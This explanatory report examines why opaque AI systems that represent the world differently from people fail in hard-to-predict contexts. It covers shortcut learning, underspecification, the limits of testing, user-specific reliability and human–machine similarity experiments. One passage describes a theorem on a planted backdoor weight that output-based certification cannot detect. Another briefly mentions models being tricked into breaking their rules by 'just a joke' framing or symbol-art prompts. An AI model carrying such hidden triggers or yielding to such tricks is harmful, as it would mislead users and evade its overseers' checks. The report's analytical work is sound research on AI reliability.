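# Why opaque AI systems that represent the world differently from people fail in contexts that are hard to predict

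## The argument and what its terms mean

Most artificial intelligence (AI) systems in use today learn their behaviour from examples instead of following rules that a programmer wrote down. They help to read medical scans, steer cars and judge who is creditworthy, and they write text and computer code, often as well as a trained person. They also make mistakes. Some of these surprise the people who rely on the systems, because a system that copes with hard cases goes wrong on one that looks easy. One explanation for the surprise is an argument in four steps:

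1. The system is opaque: people cannot read off its reasons for an output in terms they can follow and check.
2. The system represents the world differently from people, so that it treats as alike some things that people keep apart, and keeps apart some things that people treat as alike.
3. People forecast the system's failures by assuming that it resembles them.
4. Therefore people misjudge where it will fail.

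*Why humans can't trust AI* (The Conversation, 2023) gave an early, plain version of the argument. It argues that people can trust each other because they know how human minds work and can predict what others will do, but that they can't understand or predict AI.

The argument depends on a system being opaque, representing the world differently from people, and still being assumed to resemble them. If people could read the system's reasons, they could often spot a bad one before it did damage, however odd the system was. They would have less need to read its reasons if it represented the world as they do, because they could predict its behavior by imagining themselves in its place. The assumption of resemblance is a human habit, which can change as people gain experience with a particular system.

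### Training, testing and failure contexts

A neural network, the kind of program behind most current AI, is loosely inspired by the brain. In The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* (2026), Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute compares its layers of simulated neurons to the floors of a tall building. The pixels of a photograph enter at the bottom, each layer transforms them mathematically and passes the result up, and the top layer produces the output, such as the breed of the dog in the picture. Training adjusts the strengths of the connections between neurons, called "weights", so that the network's outputs on many examples move closer to the right ones.

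A language model is a neural network for text. In training, it receives a passage with the last word missing and outputs a probability for every word in its vocabulary. A separate program then changes the model's weights to make the correct word more probable. GPT-3, an early model from OpenAI, had about 175 billion weights. Chatbots go through further training, much of it based on human workers' judgements of which answers are better.

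Developers measure how well a trained model works on a test set, a collection of examples kept out of its training. Importantly, the training and test examples usually come from the same source. In *How a Simple Puzzle Reveals the Jagged Edge of AI's Abilities*, Bhatia (2026) gives an example small enough to understand completely. He trained a small language model on the 15 puzzle, in which a player slides fifteen numbered tiles around a four-by-four grid until they are in order. An ordinary program solved a million randomly scrambled boards, and the model learned to continue these written-out solutions move by move. When Bhatia tested the model on 3,000 new boards, it solved all but two.

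He then gave the model a board one move away from the solution. It made a few moves and lost by trying to slide a tile that could not move. It also failed on a board that was already solved, where the right response was to stop. The model was confident in its first wrong moves, assigning them a probability of more than 97%.

The scrambling causes this. Most random boards need at least 30 moves, and only about one in three million is within 20 moves of the solution. A million training boards would therefore probably include none of these easy ones, and 3,000 test boards would almost certainly include none. Every training solution did pass through a board one move from the end, but it didn't start there.

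Researchers use the term *distribution shift* for a difference between the inputs a system was trained and tested on and those it receives in use. Nearly solved boards are a *failure context* for Bhatia's model, meaning circumstances in which a system errs far more often than its average error rate suggests. The model's average was correct for random boards but gave no useful indication of how often it would err on nearly solved ones. Testing it on more random boards would hardly have helped. The problem can be worse under *underspecification*, where many models fit the training and test data equally well but behave differently on other inputs.

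### Opacity and representation

Bhatia could diagnose the failure because the task was tiny and he had generated all the data himself. Few people who depend on an AI system are in that position, and looking inside the network helps less than one might expect. Scientific American describes how the researcher Dean Pomerleau tried to work out where his neural network had gone wrong. Such networks spread what they have learned across the whole network, rather than keeping it in one block of memory, in a form that is extremely hard to decipher.

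In this report, a system is *opaque* if people can't understand how it produces its outputs, even when they have all of its weights. Opacity therefore differs from secrecy, as when a company refuses to publish its model's weights. A commentary in Communications of the ACM calls deep learning (the training of many-layered networks) a white box because all the arithmetic is visible, but adds, "We just can't force the results into our familiar concepts." *Explainability* is the extent to which people can obtain reasons for an output that they can follow and that match the process behind it. A fluent explanation that is unrelated to that process doesn't help people predict the next output.

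A *representation* is the internal encoding by which a system treats some inputs as alike and others as different. Mitchell describes a network that was highly accurate at classifying images of skin lesions as benign or malignant. It was more likely to output "malignant" if the image contained a ruler, because rulers often appeared in the training images of malignant lesions. The network was grouping images partly by the ruler, while a dermatologist would group them by how the lesion looked. Its trainers did not notice this at first.

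A test score may hide such differences. In *Machine understanding* (2026), Chen, Grimm and colleagues imagine two programs that predict how far an object falls in a given number of seconds. One looks up the answer in a table of past observations and is right on 83% of the test. The other uses Newton's formula, ignores air resistance and is right on 76%. The table scores higher, but only the formula works for a time that nobody has measured. The argument about failures depends on how a system represents things and how its behaviour generalises to new cases, so it would hold even if no machine had a mind. It doesn't need to settle whether either program "understands" falling objects, which depends on what one means by the word.

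*Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?*, an essay about artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most intellectual work), argues that a machine could end up with categories other than ours because there may be many workable ways to divide up the world, and the human way reflects human needs and human brains. Other categories may work better for some tasks, such as predicting the results of physics experiments. But the essay expects systems to use human categories for everyday objects, since there may be no better way to pick out dogs reliably than by the features people use. These claims about future systems rest on reasoning rather than experiments. They make it plausible that the second step of the argument holds for some subjects and fails for others, though only measurement can settle whether it does.

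### How people foresee one another's mistakes

People are fairly good at guessing when other people will go wrong. *AI Mistakes Are Very Different from Human Mistakes* (Schneier and Sanders, 2025), an essay in IEEE Spectrum, describes the patterns that make this possible. People tend to make mistakes at the edge of what they know. Their mistakes cluster, so one slip in calculus makes further slips in calculus likely, and they make more mistakes when they are tired or distracted. They also tend to admit ignorance, so a person who is bad at calculus will often answer "I don't know". Institutions have built safeguards around these patterns, such as rotating casino dealers and counting surgical instruments after an operation.

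The two authors argue that language models do not follow this pattern. The models' errors are spread more evenly over topics, so a model might be as likely to get a calculus question wrong as to claim that cabbages eat goats. It also expresses the same confidence when it is wrong as when it is right.

Clustering also means that an observer can learn a lot about a person from one success. Dubourg, Dheilly and colleagues (2025), in *Using the Nested Structure of Knowledge to Infer What Others Know*, found that human knowledge is nested, so whoever knows a rare fact tends to know the common facts on the same subject. They told 848 American adults that somebody had correctly answered one of 15 questions about superheroes, American history or astronomy, and asked which of the other 14 that person had also got right. Of the participants, 49% came within two points of the correct total, compared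 with 23% expected by chance. Among those who knew least about the subject, 46% did.

The bar exam, which most American lawyers must pass before they can practise, relies on the same kind of inference. It samples a small part of the knowledge and skill a lawyer needs, and examiners can assume that a person who does well on it has most of the rest. A pass is weaker evidence about a language model because, as Mitchell points out, tests designed for people rest on unstated assumptions, such as that the candidate has not memorised large portions of the internet. The model's pass is evidence of how it handles bar exam questions, but much weaker evidence of how it would handle a client's problem that is unlike any of them.

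People predict each other imperfectly. In the three experiments of *Predicting others' memory performance*, subjects' predictions of what others would remember were better than chance, but less accurate than their predictions of what they would remember themselves.

Schneier and Sanders also point out that models sometimes make mistakes similar to people's. Small changes in the wording of a question can completely change a model's answer, and survey researchers know the same effect in people. Some models retrieve facts from the beginning and end of a long document better than from the middle, much like a distracted reader. Some tricks that get a model to break its rules, such as claiming that a request is only a joke, would also work on a person. But one group of researchers got models to answer dangerous questions by spelling them out in pictures made of typed symbols, which would not work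 on a person.

Their essay gives illustrations but no error counts. Its phrase "seemingly random" could mislead, because the argument requires errors that follow a pattern people do not see. If errors fell evenly across all topics, the average error rate would be a good guide everywhere and there would be no failure contexts to predict. The errors of Bhatia's puzzle model do follow such a pattern, clustering tightly among the easiest boards, where a person would hardly think to look.

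The essay's examples are also dated. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, tested a new model from Anthropic and concluded that its unevenness "is no longer about simple errors or hallucinations", which makes it harder to describe. He asked the model to recreate a notoriously demanding literature course that the poet W. H. Auden taught in 1941. The first version was accurate but joyless, and the model did not notice the problem on its own. Mollick could not always tell whether he was looking at a weakness, a difference in taste or his own failure to say what he wanted. Lapses like these are hard to identify as failures and even harder to predict.

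There is reason to expect that people apply their habits of predicting one another to machines. According to *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), people judge an AI system's suggestions much as they would a human colleague's, and fluent language encourages this. *Stop Making Unscientific AGI Performance Claims* (2024) adds that people readily use their own experience to make sense of a chatbot, and that experts are inclined to do this as well as laypeople. Forecasting experiments also suggest that people carry these habits over. Subjects in *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025) overestimated how closely a model's choices would match human ones, and those in *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) expected an AI's different abilities to rise and fall together even after seeing evidence that they did not.

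### Opacity and difference are independent

A system can be a "black box" without being "alien", or the reverse, though people often treat the two as one complaint. Human experts, for example, are opaque. Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, review evidence that much human decision-making has transparency problems, and suspect that critics hold AI to an unrealistically high standard. The reasons people give after a decision often don't match how they reached it.

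Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, grants all this and replies that human opacity is at least "stable and uniform across humans", whereas AI systems change fast and develop from very different data and goals. Hill asserts this contrast without measuring it, but is right about where the problem lies. A surgeon cannot fully explain her hunches, but her colleagues can still guess when she will go wrong because their own hunches work in much the same way.

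An experiment in *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms* (Popowski, Vasconcelos and colleagues, 2026) separates being opaque from representing the world differently from people. Each of 1,250 participants saw a feed of political posts ranked by one of 25 algorithms and, without being told the rule, predicted which of two new posts the algorithm would rank higher. One algorithm used GPT-4o, a large language model, to rate the quality of the writing. Its workings are opaque, but its ratings match a concept people already have, and participants predicted its rankings well. Another ranked posts by the share of their punctuation marks that were commas. Anyone could follow that rule once told it, but readers don't pay attention to commas, and participants did little better than guess. Accuracy averaged 85% when the rule was a single familiar concept that the algorithm applied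 as people would, and 54% otherwise, while guessing would give 50%. However, participants were predicting rankings rather than errors, and someone who can predict most of a system's rankings may still have no idea which ones it will get wrong.

A system can also differ from people without surprising them. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of the pocket calculator, which is superhuman at arithmetic but cannot use language. People rely on it without hesitation because they know what to expect. The paper suggests that enough experience, or an easily noticed pattern of errors, could also teach users what to expect from a less familiar system.

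### Four claims that need different evidence

The argument supports the conclusion that people mispredict failures, if its four steps hold. Writers on the subject often shift from this conclusion to related claims that are weaker or much stronger.

The claim that models fail differently from people is only about errors. Researchers test it by giving people and models the same items and comparing which ones each gets wrong. Comparing accuracy is not enough, because two test-takers who both score 90% may miss the same questions or have no mistakes in common.

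The calculator shows that a system's failures are not necessarily hard to predict just because it represents the world differently from people. The relevant experiments let people watch a system work, ask them to predict where it will fail next, and check their answers. The results may well depend on who is predicting and how much they have seen.

The claim that nobody can predict the failures by any method is much stronger. A single working method would refute it for the cases that method covers, even if the method involved no human insight. For example, a developer can train a separate program, called a failure predictor, to estimate whether a model's answer will be correct before the model gives it. Failed attempts at prediction cannot establish the claim, because the next attempt might succeed. Establishing it would take a theoretical argument that the available data do not contain the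 information needed to predict the failures.

Testing the claim that these failures do more harm than human ones requires records from actual use that show how often the system errs, how many errors somebody catches in time, how much harm the rest do, and how people doing the same job compare. Schneier and Sanders do not rely on this claim, because they distinguish AI mistakes by "their weirdness" rather than by their frequency or severity. A system that makes baffling errors may injure fewer people than a tired professional who makes familiar ones. But hospitals and other institutions developed their checks around human error, so unfamiliar mistakes may get past them more often. Whether this outweighs a lower error rate will vary from one use to another.

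## Theory: why good test results leave failure contexts unknown

Until a system has a record in actual use, test results are the main evidence of how it will behave. But a model can pass a large test and still have failure contexts nobody knows about. This can happen because a bad rule would score the same as a good one however long the test was, or because the test is too short for a rare circumstance to turn up.

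### Two classifiers with the same score

Suppose a developer trains two classifiers to tell photographs of cows from photographs of camels. In all her training and test images, the cows stand on grass and the camels on sand. One classifier relies on the animal's shape and the other on the background. Each misreads its cue in 2% of images, so both score 98%. More photographs from the same places would not help her choose between them, because shape and background would still indicate the same answer.

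In use, 5% of the photographs show a cow on sand or a camel on grass. The shape classifier is still right 98% of the time. The background classifier is right on 98% of the ordinary photographs, but on the unusual ones it is right only when it misreads the background, which happens 2% of the time. Its overall accuracy is therefore 0.95 × 98% + 0.05 × 2% = 93.2%. If the developer monitored only this average, she would see accuracy fall by about five points and might attribute this to poorer photographs, without seeing that the classifier gets nearly every cow on sand wrong.

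Anyone who knows which cue the classifier uses can easily predict these failures, but a person who has seen only the 98% test score, and assumes the classifier recognises cows from the animal itself, will be surprised by them.

Real photographs contain many more than two cues. If 20 of them agree in all the training and test images, a model might rely on any non-empty set of them, and there are 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 such sets. A tester who knows the 20 cues can change one at a time and see whether the output changes, instead of checking every set. But this can miss a model that follows the majority of several cues, because changing one leaves the majority intact. It also can't detect reliance on a cue that is missing from her list.

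### Why models learn shortcuts

The grass in this example is a *shortcut*, a cue that predicts the right answer in the training data but is not what people mean by the category. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) used the idea in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* to connect failures that researchers had been studying under many different names. They trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. The stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement but fell to random guessing when the shapes appeared elsewhere, because it had learned their location. Counting white pixels would also have worked on the training data, since the moons were smaller, and nothing in that data indicated that people meant the shape.

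Ordinary testing catches a network that has merely memorised its training examples, because the network will do badly on held-out ones. Geirhos and colleagues point out that a shortcut passes this test, because it works on everything from the same source as the training data. Only examples that differ systematically from that data, such as stars in new places, expose the shortcut.

It is harder to explain why the network learned location when a person would use shape. Geirhos and colleagues suggest a principle of least effort, in which the network learns whatever is easiest. Under the most common training objective, learning tends to stop once a simple cue works. *One-Pixel Shortcut* (2022) describes the same preference in later research: when easy features are enough to classify the training images correctly, networks tend to learn those and neglect the features that make up the object.

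How easily a network learns a pattern depends on its design, the data and the training method, so human intuition is a poor guide to which patterns are easy. Knowing the design can help. For example, a convolutional network applies the same detectors all over an image, so it could not have learned the location shortcut. But researchers usually find it hard to work out which assumptions a design builds in.

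People have also wrongly assumed that animals solve tasks the way people do. Geirhos and colleagues describe rats that seemed to navigate a maze by seeing subtle differences in colour, although rats have poor colour vision. The rats were smelling the paint, and their apparent ability disappeared when the experimenters controlled for smell.

Students also take shortcuts, such as memorising a chapter without understanding it. Teachers know this trick and can set essay questions that defeat it. Shortcuts lead to surprises mainly when the examiner does not know which ones to expect. The examples from 2020 come mostly from image classifiers that are now old. The theory establishes only that a good score on familiar data cannot rule out shortcuts, so experiments are needed to find out how often current models take them.

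### Underspecification

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) attributes the problem to underspecification as well as shortcuts in the data. Underspecification means that models with equally good test scores behave differently in other contexts.

Suppose some of the cow photographs were so blurred that only the grass indicated a cow. The model with the highest test score would then have to use the grass, and every well-trained model would share the defect. When training is underspecified, a model that ignores the grass could score just as well, but nothing in the training procedure favours it. Choices that the developer considers trivial, such as the random numbers that set the starting weights, may determine which model she gets. This makes failures harder to predict, because a careful study of the data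 might reveal a defect that every model shares, but not one that a particular training run produced by chance.

Their simplest illustration is a textbook epidemic model with two unknowns: β, the rate at which an infected person passes on the disease, and D, the number of days a person stays infectious. While almost everyone is still susceptible, infections grow exponentially at the rate β − 1/D, and early case counts can be used to estimate only this difference. A growth rate of 0.2 per day fits both β = 0.3 with D = 10 and β = 1.2 with D = 1. With the first pair, each infected person initially infects three others, and the model predicts that 30% of the population will be ill at the peak, while with the second, each infects 1.2 others and the peak is 1.5%. Even with exactly the right form of model and perfect early data, the forecaster cannot choose between the two pairs without outside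 knowledge, such as a clinical study of how long patients stay infectious.

D'Amour and colleagues also analysed a simple neural network in which the first layer of weights is random and training sets only the second. In the limit of very large networks and data sets, two copies with different random weights have indistinguishable error on data like the training data. Yet for either copy, some small shift in the inputs roughly triples its error and hardly affects the other copy. The direction of this shift depends on the random weights, so it can be calculated from the weights but not from the training data, the design and the exact test score. The result proves that such hidden weaknesses are possible, but networks in practical use are more complicated, so it doesn't show how common the weaknesses are.

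To look for the effect in practice, the team trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, then a standard image classifier, changing only the random seed. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, the copies averaged 75.9% accuracy, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the photographs, they averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A copy's score on the clean photographs was practically no help in predicting its score on the pixelated ones.

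Most of that drop was common to all the copies, and an engineer could have guessed that heavy pixelation would do damage. Underspecification accounts for the differences between the copies, which are much smaller than the drop but show more clearly in the individual answers. Two copies typically disagreed on 16% of the ordinary photographs, but on 51% of those in ObjectNet, a collection that shows familiar objects in varied positions and settings. For a larger and more accurate classifier, the figures were 6% and 25%. Developers can run several copies side by side and treat disagreement as a warning that an input is unfamiliar, but they will get no warning if all the copies have learned the same shortcut.

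Chance can also determine how heavily a model relies on a shortcut. The team trained 100 versions of BERT, an early language model, to judge how similar two sentences are, and all of them matched human ratings about equally well. They then checked whether each version rated a sentence about, say, a doctor walking as more similar to one about a man walking or one about a woman walking. In some versions, the gap between the two ratings followed the actual share of women in each profession fairly closely, with a correlation of 0.7, while in others the correlation was only 0.3.

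Ten copies of a system that detects eye disease in photographs of the retina also varied more in accuracy on images from a type of camera absent from training than on the standard test. Two of the copies gave about equally trustworthy probabilities on the four familiar types of camera, but the trustworthiness of their probabilities differed markedly on the new type. A clinic with a new type of camera therefore could not safely rely on another clinic's good experience with a retrained copy of the same system.

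*Prediction certification cannot replace explanation certification* (Shakhovska, Izonin and Mitoulis, 2026) later turned this point into a theorem. The proof takes a reliable model and gives a copy of it one extra weight, attached to an input feature that is always zero in the test data. The feature might be a sensor that stays silent in normal conditions, or a trigger that an attacker has planted. Because the extra weight multiplies zero, both models give identical outputs on every test case, so neither accuracy nor any other check based on those outputs can pick out the altered copy better than chance. When the feature becomes active, the copy starts to give wrong answers. The paper also proves an approximate version for features that are nearly silent.

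Shakhovska and colleagues conclude that certifying a model against such failures requires access to its internal structure. This is a little too strong as practical advice, because a tester who switched the feature on would expose the altered copy without looking inside it. The theorem does not cover such a test because it concerns only data like those used for certification. But the tester would have to think of that feature. Similarly, an inspector who looked inside the model and found the extra weight would still have to work out when it would matter. The researchers also state that they constructed an example and did not show that deployed models typically contain such a feature.

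### What a run without failures establishes

If a failure context is rare within the tested conditions, a short test can easily miss it. Suppose a system completes n independent trials without a failure. If its true failure rate were p, the probability of this would be (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that to 5% gives p as roughly 3/n, so the tester can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is no higher than about 3/n. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, reminded surgeons of this rule when some were claiming keyhole operations without a death. A surgeon who has done 100 operations without a certain complication can rule out only rates above about 3%. This figure is a pessimistic limit, not an estimate of the actual rate, and *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* points out that combining several such limits compounds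 the pessimism.

If a system passes 10,000 tests without a failure, the 95% upper limit on its failure rate is about 3 in 10,000. The system could still always fail in a context that arises once in 100,000 cases. The probability that 10,000 tests include no such case is (1 − 0.00001)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.90. The tester would need about 300,000 cases for a 95% chance of including at least one. A service that handles a million cases a day would fail in this context about ten times a day.

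Most AI systems make some errors in testing, and these can hide a failure context even when the test includes it. A classifier with 98% accuracy makes about 200 errors on 10,000 test images, with a standard deviation of about 14. A context that covers one image in 1,000, and in which the classifier always fails, adds only about ten errors, so the total would not look unusual. To find the context, somebody would have to notice that those ten errors had something in common, which is especially hard if people don't use the shared feature to sort images.

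Engineers ran into the limits of testing long before neural networks became common. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) discussed the requirement that critical systems in airliners have fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. They calculated that if an observer starts with no opinion about a program and sees it run for some time without failing, the chance that it will run for the same time again without failing is only 50%. Even odds of a billion hours without failure would therefore require a billion hours of successful testing, which is more than 114,000 years.

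Butler and Finelli reached a similar result in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* for a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. On average, it would take more than a million years of testing to see a single failure with one copy of the system, or 114 years with 10,000 copies running at once.

Some systems don't need impractically long tests. If a system receives one input a month and testers can run each input in a tenth of a second, Butler and Finelli put the expected test time at 16 days. Ashmore (2014) likewise argued in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case.

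Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, accepted that much faster computers had made very long simulated tests feasible, but wrote that it then becomes doubtful whether the simulation and the method of judging the outputs can be trusted. They also denied having set a fixed numerical limit on what engineers can demonstrate, since the limit varies from system to system.

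Many uses of AI don't need a failure rate as low as one in a billion hours. For a target of one failure in 1,000 cases, 3,000 representative tests without a failure would be enough.

People who need more assurance than testing can provide must begin with strong grounds for confidence. In other kinds of engineering, Littlewood and Strigini write, these can come from a well-understood theory, a simple design or small changes to a design with a long history. They can also come from overload tests, since a bridge that holds 100 tonnes will hold 50. Overload tests don't give this assurance for software, because its failures come from specific, non-obvious combinations of events rather than from too much of some identifiable stress. For example, Bhatia's puzzle model solved boards that needed 30 moves but failed on a board that needed one.

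A developer's past successes give only limited assurance about its next product. If all we know about a method is that it has produced n adequate products in n attempts, Littlewood and Strigini put the probability that the next product will be adequate at (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes, the next product still has a one-in-twelve chance of being inadequate, even on the generous assumption that it is just like the old ones. More elaborate arguments also have a mixed record. Strigini (2025) remarked in *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight* that expensive analyses supporting claims of very improbable accidents "are so often wrong".

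### Reliability depends on the user

All these calculations depend on the tests resembling actual use, which differs from person to person. Software engineers describe a person's use with an *operational profile*, which lists the demands a user makes on a system and how often each arises. The probability of failure on the next demand is the sum of the frequencies of the demands on which the system fails, so two people can run the same program and experience very different reliability.

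Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, applies this idea to chatbots and similar services. He cites an evaluation in which GPT-4o scored 90.9% on one reading test and 55.2% on another. The model therefore has no single true reliability, because its accuracy depends on each user's mix of questions. A user nine-tenths of whose questions were like those in the first test, and the rest like those in the second, would get right answers 87% of the time, while a user with the opposite mix would get them 59% of the time.

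The profile also has to capture how people phrase their requests. In another study that Zhao cites, changing a prompt's format without changing its meaning shifted LLaMA-2-13B's accuracy by up to 76 percentage points. Repeated tests may also provide less information than the same number of independent tests. If 2,000 answers come from a few long conversations, a misunderstanding early in one conversation can spoil many of them.

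A system with many strange failures can still be reliable for people who rarely encounter the contexts that trigger them. In a study of IBM software, about a third of the faults belonged to a class that each caused a failure only about once in 5,000 years of operation. Zhao calculates that removing 100 of these faults would prevent 0.02 failures a year, while removing a single fault that causes a failure every five years would prevent 0.2. But how often a failure context occurs depends on the user as much as on the system. A new group of users could encounter it every week, and an attacker could seek it out.

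Zhao proposes that developers make narrower claims that name the users, the version of the system, the kind of failure and the remaining uncertainty. In his hypothetical example, a company will accept a customer-support model only if it can be 95% confident that serious failures occur in fewer than 2.5% of conversations. The estimated rate in tests is 1.8%, but the upper confidence limit is 2.9%, so the company should not accept the model yet. If a test contains too many cases of one kind, a statistician can give them less weight, but weighting cannot make up for conditions that the test left out. Zhao presents his method as a research programme, and nobody has yet validated it as a whole.

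### Whether a track record is enough

People may have good grounds for relying on a system even if they can neither read its reasons nor test it in every condition. In *Grounds for trust*, Durán and Formanek (2018) make this case for computer simulations. They call a process opaque to a person who cannot access and check all the steps that justify its result. Most scientific simulations are opaque in this sense because they have too many steps for any human to follow. Durán and Formanek argue that scientists are still justified in believing the results if the simulation is reliable, meaning that it produces trustworthy results most of the time. Similarly, someone who owns a reliable espresso machine can expect another good cup tomorrow without having seen what happens inside it.

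Durán and Formanek name four sources of evidence that a program is reliable: checks of the program against its mathematical model and of its results against measurements, agreement between differently built models, a history of successful and unsuccessful use, and expert knowledge.

Defenders of opaque medical AI argue from the history of medicine that careful measurement of results is often a better guide than a convincing explanation. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because of a plausible theory that removing as much breast tissue as possible would keep cancer from returning, but clinical trials eventually showed that the theory was false. Defenders add that patients will suffer if hospitals reject the more accurate of two tools only because nobody can explain it.

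The main reply is that a record is evidence only about conditions like those in which people collected it. Durán and Formanek themselves say only that a reliable process is very likely to be reliable again "in a similar situation", all else being equal. The owner of an espresso machine has a fair idea of which changes might spoil the coffee, such as stale beans or hard water. With an AI system, people may misjudge what counts as similar. To a person, a cow on sand is much like a cow on grass, and a retinal photograph from a new camera is much like any other. The record applies to the new conditions only if these differences do not affect the model's accuracy, and that depends on a representation that people cannot see.

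The evidence for reliability is also weaker for a trained network than for a simulation. A physicist can check a simulation against the equations it is supposed to solve, but nobody has written equations that specify which images show a cow. Agreement between several networks proves little if they all learned from the same photographs. The evidence for a network's reliability is therefore mostly a record of its results under particular conditions.

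People who rely on an explanation of a model have to test whether it is true. But a true explanation can help them predict failures that a record of ordinary cases would not reveal. If a developer learns that her cow classifier uses the background, she can predict that it will fail on cows standing on sand before she has any photographs of cows on beaches. She can then confirm this with a few dozen pictures, instead of waiting for unusual cases to turn up by chance.

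The case for relying on a track record is therefore strong when a task is frequent, its conditions are stable and people soon notice errors. An explanation of how the system works adds little assurance in such cases, and insisting on one could mean choosing a worse tool. The case weakens as conditions change or as the tolerable failure rate becomes too low to measure. People then need another reason to expect the system to work, such as an accurate account of the cues it uses or tests that deliberately vary those cues. Such tests do not require anyone to understand the whole system.

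*On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, a review of the medical debate, finds compelling arguments against letting opaque algorithms act on their own, but not against every medical AI tool that lacks an explanation. A doctor who reviews each output may catch errors in conditions that past results do not cover, if she can recognise them as errors.

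## Experiments that compare human and machine representations

Researchers can study whether a classifier groups animals the way people do by having people and networks judge which things are alike, and comparing the answers. This is more direct than using a test score, which doesn't measure this. These experiments provide evidence on whether AI systems represent the world differently from people, which is the second step of the argument. They provide less evidence on whether the differences cause failures, because most of them record judgements of similarity rather than mistakes.

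### The odd-one-out task

In the most common experiment, a participant sees three pictures, say of a cat, a dog and a spoon, and picks the one that is least like the others. Someone who picks the spoon has judged that the cat and the dog belong together, without having to explain why. If a wolf replaces the spoon, the same person might put the dog with the wolf and leave out the cat. Because the choice depends on the third object, researchers define the similarity of two objects as the probability that people will put them together, averaged over many third objects.

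Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues (2025), in *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans*, used 4.7 million of these choices, covering 1,854 objects. That many objects can form just over a billion triplets, so the choices cover less than half a percent of them. To fill in the rest, researchers recover a "similarity space" from the choices they have:

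1. They give every object a list of numbers, random at first and never negative. Each position in the list is a *dimension*.
2. They calculate the similarity S of two objects by multiplying their numbers position by position and adding up the results. Two objects are similar if they both score highly on the same dimensions.
3. They turn the three similarities in a triplet into probabilities. The probability that a person puts the cat with the dog is e^S(cat, dog) divided by the sum of e^S for all three pairs. If the cat and dog have a similarity of 2 and the other two pairs have 0, this is 7.4/9.4, or 79%.
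4. They adjust the numbers until the choices people actually made become as probable as possible, while pushing most numbers towards zero and dropping dimensions that hardly any object uses.

The procedure doesn't specify what the dimensions mean, so people label each one afterwards by looking at the objects that score highest on it. These might all be foods, or all be round.

Mahner and colleagues applied the same test to VGG-16, a neural network that classifies images. They ran 24,102 photographs of the same objects through the network and recorded the activity in the layer just before its output. For each triplet, they calculated which two photographs produced the most similar activity and counted the third as the odd one out. They did this for 20 million triplets and recovered a space from the results in the same way as for people.

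### Dimensions that look human

The human space had 68 dimensions and the network's had 70. Raters who didn't know whether a dimension came from people or the network sorted the dimensions into *semantic* ones, about what a thing is or is for, and *visual* ones, about how it looks. Semantic dimensions clearly dominated the human space. The network's space had many more dimensions that were visual or a mix of the two than the human space did, such as one for things that are both green and organic.

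At first, many of the network's dimensions seemed easy to understand. To check them, Mahner and colleagues made heat maps of the parts of a photograph that raised a dimension's score, generated images that would score as highly as possible, and changed an object's colour, shape or background to see whether the score moved as expected. The results largely agreed with the labels people had given the dimensions.

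The researchers then compared each human dimension with the network dimension that resembled it most. Correlations reached 0.80 for the best pairs and fell steadily for the rest. Even closely matched dimensions differed in some ways. Some photographs of animals scored very low on the network's "animal" dimension, while cages, mesh and some natural objects scored high. Its "string" dimension included things that people did not see as string-like, perhaps because they were thin and curvy.

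This is a serious problem for predicting failures by inspecting a network and naming what it has learned. The label "animal" fits the dimension well on typical photographs, so a person who has seen only those would expect an empty cage to score low. The label is least reliable on unusual images, where a prediction would be most useful.

In a sizable fraction of triplets, the network made the same choice as people but relied on different dimensions. Counting how often they agree would therefore overstate how similar the network is to people.

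The bias is not limited to VGG-16, which is an old network. The raters also judged four other networks, and all had a larger share of visual and mixed dimensions than people did. The bias was smaller in CLIP, which learned by matching pictures with their captions. The comparison may be a little unfair to networks, because people had time to think about what the objects were. Mahner and colleagues also acknowledge that human vision may itself rely mostly on visual properties for basic object recognition.

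A single similarity space also simplifies human judgement. *Context Sensitivity Improves Human-Machine Visual Alignment* (2026) cites the psychologist Amos Tversky's argument against treating similarity as a distance, because people's judgements depend on context and they may consider A more similar to B than B is to A. A fixed list of numbers for each object can't fully capture these effects, whether it describes a person's representation of the object or a network's.

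### Close and distant comparisons

Random triplets mostly contain objects from three different categories, so they can't separate fine distinctions from broad ones. *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels* (Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues, 2025) introduced a data set called Levels that separates the two. A *coarse* triplet has objects from three different categories, a *fine* triplet has three from the same category, and a *class-boundary* triplet has two from one category and one from another. The researchers collected answers from 473 people and showed each triplet to five of them.

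They scored a network by how often it picked the same odd one out as most people did. Random guessing would match the majority's choice a third of the time. For comparison, they calculated how often one person agreed with the majority of the others who saw the same triplet.

| Kind of triplet | Agreement among people | Unmodified vision models | After AligNet training (described below) |
|---|---|---|---|
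| Coarse | 62% | 36–57% | 66–69% |
| Fine | 66% | 46–63% | 59–63% |
| Class boundary | 89% | 70–94% | about 93% |

The unmodified models did best on class boundaries, which ordinary classifiers learn to draw. As long as a classifier labels a lizard, a dog and a fern correctly, training doesn't reward it for representing the lizard as more similar to the dog than to the fern. One of the models placed lizards close to some plants and fruits because of similar textures, colours or backgrounds. Its answers on coarse triplets were barely better than guessing.

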